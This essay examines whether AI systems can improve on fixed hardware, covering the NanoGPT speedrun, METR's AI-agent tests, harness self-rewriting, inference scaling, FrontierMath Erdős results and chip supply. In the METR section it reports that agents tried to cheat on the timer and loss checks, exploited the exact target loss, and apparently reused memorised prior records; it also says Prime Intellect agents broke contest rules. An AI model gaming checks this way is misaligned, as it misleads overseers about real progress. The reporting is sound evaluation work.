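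The theorems don't give any reason to expect such gains either. If the best possible program for a problem takes 2ᵏ steps, Levin search is within a constant factor of optimal, but both the program and the search are useless for large k. The theorems also compare the best program with universal search, which isn't how today's AI systems work. An AI system that is thousands of times better than universal search at some task might have a lot of room for improvement or almost none.

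Levin's bound implies that, on problems with checkable answers, no l-bit program can be more than 2ˡ times as fast as universal search. For a program that fills a terabyte of memory, this limit is too large to be useful for forecasting, as is the number of possible programs.

The constant shrinks if the search starts with better guesses about which programs to try. Levin's search divides time among programs by length alone, so a 100-bit solution gets one part in 10³⁰ of the time. If past experience justified giving that solution a millionth of the time, the search would reach it about 10²⁴ times sooner on the same hardware. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver does this by reusing its earlier successes. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one. If the next solution needs only 20 more bits, the search takes at most about 8 million times as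 long as the solution itself, instead of 10³⁰ times. That is still far too slow for most purposes, and reusing old solutions helps only if new problems resemble old ones. Schmidhuber leaves open which generally useful theorems a designer should add to a Gödel machine's axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

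## Measured gains from redesigning programs on unchanged hardware

The theorems on universal search allow both tiny and enormous gains on a fixed machine, so their size has to be measured. One of the most detailed public records of such gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on a fixed set of chips.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

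The contest began in May 2024 with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same program took 90 minutes on eight A100s, the previous generation, according to a copy of the contest's rules on Ecosyste.ms. Every entry has to run on eight H100s, so contestants can't gain speed by using newer chips. The model may use about 124 million weights per token (a word or piece of a word), as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Training has to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from a web dataset called FineWeb. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and 3.28 corresponds to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change almost everything else in the training program.

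By April 2026 they had set 82 records, counting the starting program, and cut the time to under a minute and a half. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the total speedup at 33-fold. On average, each new record was about 4% faster than the one before.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training, which cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Another contestant cut it from 7.8 minutes to 7.2 by borrowing a design from image processing that passes information directly from early layers of the model to late ones. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that the program relies on, took little thought and gave 8%. By 2025 contestants were trying to save single seconds, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*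 attributes a one-second saving to a faster routine for multiplying symmetric matrices.

In a separate note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together sped up training 31-fold, by the source of their main idea. Techniques that contestants copied from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted by 3.0, and their own inventions by 1.6, which multiply to roughly the total. So most of the speedup came from catching up with research that others had already done, often on other hardware. The contest shows how much training time better programs can save on eight chips, but it doesn't show that researchers limited to eight chips could have discovered all those improvements. Since January 2025, when most of the copying was over, training time has fallen by 57%, a speedup of about 2.3-fold.

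METR also estimated how much human work the improvements took. Two prolific contributors remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were too low for those six. This gave around 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The whole contest took an estimated 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

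The true amount of work is probably higher than METR's estimate. One of the contributors spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the work of the researchers whose techniques the contestants copied. METR was surprised to find that a 1% gain required about as much work when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half, though it doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

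### The cost of reaching GPT-2's level since 2019

Karpathy's 45-minute program already included five years of progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by the METR economist Parker Whitfill that training a model to GPT-2's loss on the same hardware has become 700 times faster since 2019. If the speedrun accounts for a factor of 31, better programs must have contributed a factor of about 23 before it began.

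The size of such a gain depends on the chip used for the comparison. Whitfill's figure includes the benefit of using 16-bit numbers, which many newer chips process much faster than 32-bit ones. Switching to 16-bit numbers would save less time on a chip without circuits for them.

Karpathy's estimate of the fall in cost includes the effect of newer hardware. As Willison (2026) quotes him, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. By January 2026 Karpathy could match its average score on 22 tests in three hours on eight H100s for about $73, a 600-fold reduction. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold reduction by 11 leaves a factor of about 54 for better programs and data. However, the H100 speed he uses applies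 only if the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. At the chip's ordinary speed, computation became only about 5.5 times cheaper, and better programs and data account for a factor of over 100.

The two results are compatible despite the remaining difference from Whitfill's 700, because a method can save more on one measure than on another. Whitfill uses the loss, while Karpathy uses test scores and reproduces the largest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion weights.

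### What AI models added to the speedrun

People made nearly all of these improvements. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent along with a person, and one of those agents, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. Nobody knows how many failed attempts these records took or how closely people guided the agents. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran coding agents on the speedrun, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method.

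In a more controlled test, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each model had up to five days and could run experiments on 32 H100s, but the finished program still had to run on eight. In most runs, experiments used 70–90% of the money. The program's hardware was therefore fixed, but the search for improvements had four times as many chips.

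Training times vary from run to run, so METR repeated the timing of each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the rate METR estimates for humans, spending $10,000 would have made training about 4% faster.

The models did better than people on small budgets. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the amount of money at which the model and a human make equal progress. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and beyond those amounts people made more progress for the same money. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If a person could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizons would drop to $120 and $160.

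The best changes were real engineering improvements. GPT-5.5 used its training logs to identify slow data loading and rewrote the loader, for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 rearranged the training schedule and saved about 60 of its 1,450 steps. Other changes exploited the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

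In early versions of the task, agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents couldn't edit. METR also discarded runs that started from record 12, because the models appeared to have prior knowledge of later contestants' improvements, which would have looked like new discoveries. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements".

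Running a model twice doesn't necessarily double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose 100 improvements remain and an agent can find only 20 of them. If its first run finds 15, a second can add at most five. A person may work more slowly but can eventually find the others. A stronger model can find improvements that a weaker one can't, so METR's results are weak evidence of what later models could do. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. It also tested the models working alone, although most researchers use AI as an assistant.

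### Room left in the starting program

Anthropic reports far larger gains on a similar task. The company gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that its figures aren't real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

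A 52-fold speedup means the starting code took 52 times as long as necessary. The same methods couldn't produce a similar gain on record 78 of the speedrun, because contestants had already removed most of the obvious waste. The comparison between Claude models is more informative, because each started from the same code. But the essay doesn't report how much computation each model used in its search, so part of the rise from 3x to 52x could come from longer searches.

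In his autoresearch project, Karpathy gave an AI agent a fixed budget of one H100 and about five minutes for each training run. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes to a program that trains a GPT-2-sized model and kept around 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, and he described them as real improvements but not groundbreaking research.

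Some kinds of improvement have a low limit that is easy to calculate. A kernel is the low-level code that runs on the chip, and its efficiency is the share of the chip's top speed that it achieves. A kernel at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast at the same operations. If it takes up 40% of the training time, even doubling its speed saves only 20% of the total. Further gains require a method that needs fewer operations or a number format that the chip handles faster.

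This ceiling helps explain where the speedrun's gains came from. Gundlach estimates that almost all of them came from doing fewer operations. Doing the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, because Karpathy's starting program already used the chips well. There was more waste to remove between 2019 and 2024, and Gundlach attributes a factor of a little over two in that period to using the chips better. That estimate is rough because the old prices and training details may contain errors, and the true factor could be negligible or considerably larger.

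AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved code that Google uses at scale. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models by 23%. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken only about 5% of the training time.

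AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are mostly idle. The new rule combines jobs so that less capacity goes to waste, and recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. If fixed hardware means a fixed total stock of machines, this gain comes entirely from software. It can't be repeated many times, because a scheduler can recover only capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

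### Rewriting the harness around a frozen model

An AI agent can also improve by rewriting its own harness, without any change to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and the agent can read and edit the harness. The changes also persist, whereas a corrected answer helps with only one question.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues described in 2023. It starts with a simple program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program, scores them and returns the best one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4 as the frozen model, the improver got better over several rounds and produced versions that used known search methods such as genetic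 algorithms. It got worse with GPT-3.5, which was too weak to make useful suggestions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the idea to coding agents. The system keeps an archive of agents that all use the same frozen models. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, shows it records of tasks it failed, and has it change its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent, so an unpromising change can lead to a better one later. The system relies on test scores rather than the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require before making any of these changes.

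After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a selection of problems from SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports from software projects. On a second test, Polyglot, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The weights stayed the same, but some of the new agents generated several solutions and chose among them, so part of the gain may come from using more computation per problem.

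Chen and colleagues count 393 papers on systems that improve while in use, a category that includes changes to the harness, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. Almost all the new systems that revise their own answers check them against something outside the model, such as the result of running a program. Earlier work found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without such feedback, and sometimes make it worse. So a harness can improve reliably only at tasks with a dependable test, which include much of programming but not choosing what to research.

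A harness can make a very large difference to a score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error, without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is the text the model has in view as it works.

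Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. But the runs may have used different amounts of computation. Keeping more of a long game in view can increase the computation needed for each move, while remembering what has already failed can reduce the number of moves. The scores alone don't show which effect was larger. To isolate the gain from the better harness, the foundation would have to compare the two harnesses with equal computation per game.

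## How computing spent at run time raises capability

An unchanged model often does better just by working on a problem for longer. It can use the extra computation to write a longer chain of reasoning, to make many attempts and choose among them, or to search with a checker that tests its work along the way. Of the three versions of the fixed-hardware premise, only the one that fixes the computing budget for each answer rules out this extra computation.

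### Longer chains of reasoning

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can process the whole input in parallel, and only the layers run one after another. If the model has to answer immediately, it therefore runs no more sequential steps for a long problem than for a short one.

Suppose one of five cups hides a ball, and someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. A simple program can follow the ball by updating its record of which cup the ball is under after each swap. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), transformers that answer immediately can't do every task of this kind, however good their weights. Earlier work had shown that they can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits that may grow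 wider for longer inputs but not deeper. Following the ball through any number of swaps is outside TC⁰, unless two classes that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

A transformer that can write before it answers can easily follow the ball by noting the ball's position after each swap. Each note depends only on the previous note and the latest swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length n, the transformer gains little, and they found no concrete problem where the extra steps help. With about n steps, it can simulate any program that, like the ball-tracker, is always in one of a fixed number of states. With about n² steps, it can determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. If the number of steps may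 grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer, writing one token for each of the computer's steps. The text it has written serves as the computer's memory. To read a memory cell, the transformer has to find the token that last recorded the cell's contents, possibly among thousands. Merrill and Sabharwal turn each cell's number into a direction, so that two directions match only when the numbers are equal.

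So a limit on what a fixed program can compute can disappear when the program is allowed more steps. The transformer is no longer limited to TC⁰, even though its number of layers stays the same. Finite memory still limits it, because the written tokens take up memory. The proof also requires the model's numerical precision to increase slightly as the text gets longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) avoids that requirement and shows that a transformer with fixed depth and precision can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit if it can write polynomially many steps.

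These theorems are about inputs that grow without end, so they don't show that a real model must fail at 50 swaps. A transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering a million swaps in 20 rounds. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the hardest problems in P, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a long list of if-then rules.

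The proofs also assume weights that carry out every step correctly. If a real model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps almost never. To benefit from a long chain, a model has to learn to correct its errors or abandon a bad approach.

### Teaching a model to use the budget

Developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in 2024 with a chart of its scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage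 points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds similar slopes for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, though other combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

A model may improve steadily each time its computing budget is multiplied without reasoning well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force sampling, which makes more attempts, can produce similar gains. Its educated guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's chart provides little evidence either way.

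A reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its training and in how much it writes. In October 2025, Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tried to separate the two effects by comparing Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model that Ord assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote only as much as the earlier model, then attributed any improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer reasoning. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, training alone added 6 points, and writing up to 30 times as much added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and 92% on a practice version of AIME.

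Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to the training and half to the larger token budget. They used Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode switched off to measure the effect of the training alone, although it still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model. Ord's method corrects for this extra length, but his percentages don't show what a larger budget would have achieved without the training. The earlier model hadn't learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28 points depended on both the training and the larger budget.

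Ord estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning raised the total cost of training by only about 1%, which the developer paid once, but the longer reasoning multiplies the cost of every answer that uses it.

### Many attempts

A model can also try the same problem several times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

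probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. Repeated attempts can thus raise a model's chance of success from near zero to near certainty without improving its weights. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, so if p is one in a million, it takes about three million.

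Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same model tends to miss the same idea each time. Suppose a model solves 1% of a test's problems on the first try. If every problem has a 1% chance of being solved, 300 attempts at each would solve 95% of them. But the average would also be 1% if half the problems had a 2% chance and the other half had none. Then 300 attempts at each would solve nearly all of the first half, or just under 50% of the total. The first-try score is the same in both cases, so a forecast based on it alone could be badly wrong about how many problems more attempts would solve.

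The formula also counts a success whenever any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. If the model has only its own answers to compare, it could choose the most common one. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer appears in 1% of attempts and some wrong answer in 5%, more attempts make the model more likely to choose a wrong answer.

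An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. If a model is right 1% of the time and makes 300 attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the first answer it accepts will still be wrong about two times out of three.

### Search guided by a checker

A checker that can judge unfinished work saves far more. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If the checker sees only complete solutions, the model needs 1,024 attempts on average. If the checker can test each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in all. AlphaEvolve benefits from this by building on the program versions that have scored best so far.

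Lean, a programming language for proofs, gives mathematicians an unusually reliable checker. Its kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Lean can check the proof of each lemma (an intermediate result) as soon as the model has written it, but it can't check whether the lemma will help prove the main theorem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the crucial lemmas is "often much more difficult than proving them". Lean therefore gives the model no useful guidance for much of a hard proof.

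Writing a proof in Lean can also use up much of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a famous problem. Formalising it took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Most fields have weaker checkers. Two other benchmarks of unsolved mathematics require a concrete object or formula, which custom programs test. One also needs a language model to reject formulas that merely reproduce the required digits. The other's organisers withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.

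### What a budget bought on open Erdős problems

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark combines all three methods. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. The model works alone and can run Lean any number of times until it finds a proof or disproof or reaches a limit of $300 or 72 hours.

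Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. At $300 per problem, the total is about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

The exact spending limit affected the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300. This excluded one that cost $405. With a $500 limit, Astra would have solved three problems.

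The excluded solution was to a problem from 1931. Erdős wanted to choose n whole numbers so that every selection from them has a different total, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two work, and he conjectured that no other choice could reduce the largest number by more than a constant factor, but Astra disproved this.

Epoch made further attempts, many with larger budgets, and Astra reportedly solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600. Nearly all the rest was spent on attempts that found nothing, because nobody could tell in advance which ones would succeed.

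A single success rate describes these attempts poorly. Astra solved one problem in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four. On three others, it made three or four attempts each and succeeded once or twice. On a further 56 problems, it failed in all 172 attempts. That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, Astra should have solved about a dozen of these 61 problems rather than five, and the chance of solving a given problem six times out of six would have been about one in seven million. Varying budgets and settings account for some of the difference, but the problems clearly varied a great deal in difficulty.

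The failures don't show that Astra can't solve the other 56 problems. If it had a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row about 18% of the time. But at 1%, a 95% chance of solving any given problem would take 300 attempts, which would cost $90,000 at $300 each.

All the models had the same spending limit, so a larger budget can't explain why Astra did better. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none, which by itself would be weak evidence that Astra is more capable. But Astra solved those two problems in all ten of Epoch's attempts, at a cost of no more than $271 each time, so another model as good as Astra would almost certainly have solved them within the limit.

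Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Separating the effect of a better model from that of more computation would require knowing how much computation went into each proof, including failed attempts.

### Paying in training or at run time

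Developers have to decide how to divide extra compute between training and inference. Andy Jones studied this tradeoff in 2021, as did Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023. Ord cites estimates by Jones and Epoch that 1,000 times as much inference compute raises capability about as much as 100 times as much training compute. This rough rule predates reasoning models, but it shows that the choice depends on how much inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute.

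Suppose a company has spent $100 million on training a model and expects to spend $10 million on running it. Training a new model with 100 times as much compute would cost an extra $9.9 billion. If the new model is ten times as large, each answer also costs ten times as much, which adds $90 million, for a total of $9.99 billion. Keeping the old model and spending 1,000 times as much on each answer would add the same amount. With more customers, improving every answer through training would be cheaper.

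Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so by this rule they should spend on training to get general improvements. Someone with a few very valuable questions should spend on run-time computing instead. Research often fits that description, and Tadepalli (2026) has inference compute in mind when modelling automated AI researchers in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

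In practice, the gains from giving a model more inference eventually nearly stop. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* shows this with curves from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Ord divided the model's cost for a task by the hours the person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. A two-hour task thus cost roughly $240, about 25 times the $10 cost of a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical point, but $350 an hour at its longest horizon, 1.5 hours.

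These prices may be several times too high, because METR's cost data for OpenAI's models seem to have been provisional. Correcting them would change how the models compare with people, but not how sharply each model's costs rise near its limit.

### Whether the cost persists

Ord concludes that AI is becoming more expensive to use as it improves. He argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly, because on OpenAI's chart a hundredfold increase raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. But once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. That would leave inference as the main way to turn more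 compute into capability. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of inference per answer doesn't fall as the number of customers grows.

Epoch AI agrees that spending more on inference is often the more efficient choice, and that hard new tasks require a lot of it. But its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes that the cost lasts. It estimates, very roughly, that the price of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year. For example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, fell threefold in the eight months to December 2025. Benchmarks may overstate such declines, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

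Epoch also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. The figure comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axis had no numbers, and better reinforcement learning methods may get much more from the same compute. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as an older one's. If the slope for reinforcement learning on Ord's charts doubled, scores would rise as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as they do with inference compute.

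Much of the disagreement about cost arises because Ord looks at the price of a capability when it first appears, while Epoch looks at the price of the same capability later. Both could be right if each year's hardest tasks cost more than the last year's while every older task gets cheaper. Ord's evidence that the initial price is rising is moderate at best, because it comes from a handful of models and he didn't plot their costs against release dates.

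At Epoch's rates, a capability that costs 100 times too much when it first appears would become affordable in two to three years. How much this delay would slow self-improvement depends on the task. A company probably wouldn't pay an AI system $50,000 for a routine programming task that an engineer could do for less. It might pay that much for a better training method, because it could use the method in every later model.

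## How AI developers and AI systems obtain more computing power

A company that wants longer training runs, more experiments or longer reasoning needs more chips, and a more capable AI system helps pay for them. Customers pay more for a better system, and investors put in money because they expect more customers later. The company uses the money to buy or rent chips and the chips to improve its next system, which can then bring in more money. This loop can continue even if the AI system does no research, as long as people will pay for it.

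Cunningham and colleagues report that AI firms' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. The loop can therefore continue for years while firms spend more than they earn. It can also stop while revenue is still rising, if investors doubt that the next model will earn back its cost.

### The growing stock of chips

Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

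Sales have grown more slowly than that since 2024. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has since grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent sales make up most of the stock. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

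The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than the number of operations chips can perform per second, because it also depends on the chips' memory and their links to other chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is faster than the chip stock's 3.3-fold annual growth. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of eight. Developers can keep this up for a while by giving their largest runs a bigger share of the chips or by training for longer. But no run can use more chips than exist, so in the long term training compute can't grow faster than the stock.

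Most of the growth in computing power has come from spending more money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, which together doubled computing power every nine months. The hardware cost of these systems rose 1.9-fold a year. The computing power of a developer with a fixed budget would therefore have grown only about 1.35-fold a year (1.6 × 1.6 ÷ 1.9), taking well over two years to double.

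Spending can't grow like this indefinitely. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If total spending rose 1.9-fold a year, it would pass 10% of GDP in about three years. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Even so, Epoch's case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

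### Delays and shortages

Spending money on chips doesn't immediately produce working chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare the delays involved. Training a new leading model takes about three months. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but making as many of the new chips as there are existing chips would take roughly a year. New chip factories take years to build.

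The essay nevertheless rates hardware as a more reliable source of acceleration than software, once AI systems can do the work. It gives a 65% chance that automated chip design could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 80% for automated chip production and about 50% for software. The chip design estimate is based on past progress, in which each doubling of research effort on hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The production estimate assumes that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. These are judgements about technology that doesn't exist yet, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

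The part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic is called the logic die. To finish the chip, manufacturers join the die to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identify packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks in 2025. If there is enough memory for a million chips and enough dies for 1.5 million, the industry can make only a million.

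The chips then need a building and a power supply. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. One that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. Local opposition can stop such projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opponents in the United States forced the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had fallen through over three years. That sum would pay for only two or three sites like New Carlisle.

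Better chips do more computation with the same amount of electricity. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (Epoch AI, 2026), while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. Each year, computing power has therefore grown about 3.3-fold and electrical power about 2.3-fold. If developers could get no more electricity but could replace all their old chips, they might still increase their computing power about 1.4-fold a year.

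### Buying chips and making chips

A company can increase its computing power faster than the world's chip stock grows by outbidding others for chips. A developer with 5% of the world's chips could multiply its computing power by at most 20 this way, because it would then own them all. If new production increases the world's stock 3.3-fold a year, the stock would take about two and a half years to grow 20-fold. A rich enough company might take a large share of the existing stock much sooner, because the chips and the buildings already exist.

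AI developers can obtain computing power from competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a huge data centre owned by SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

A company that outbids others for chips can speed up its own work, but it slows down whoever would otherwise have used them. The purchase can still speed up AI progress as a whole if the buyer moves the chips from answering routine questions to research. Each chip can be moved this way only once, so further growth depends on factories making more chips.

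### When the economic loop speeds itself up

Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement brings in enough money and improves research enough to make the next round proportionally larger. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth. Discoveries in one field of research help others, and economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

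Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to five things that AI developers accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experiment compute and inference compute. For every pair, they ask how much faster one would accumulate if there were 1% more of the other. The answers form a five-by-five matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly all the loops reinforce one another. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs.

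They then show that this is the same as requiring three loops to add up to more than 1:

software loop: pc / (1 − f)

training purchases: y(t + d)

research purchases: yc(x + n) / (1 − f)

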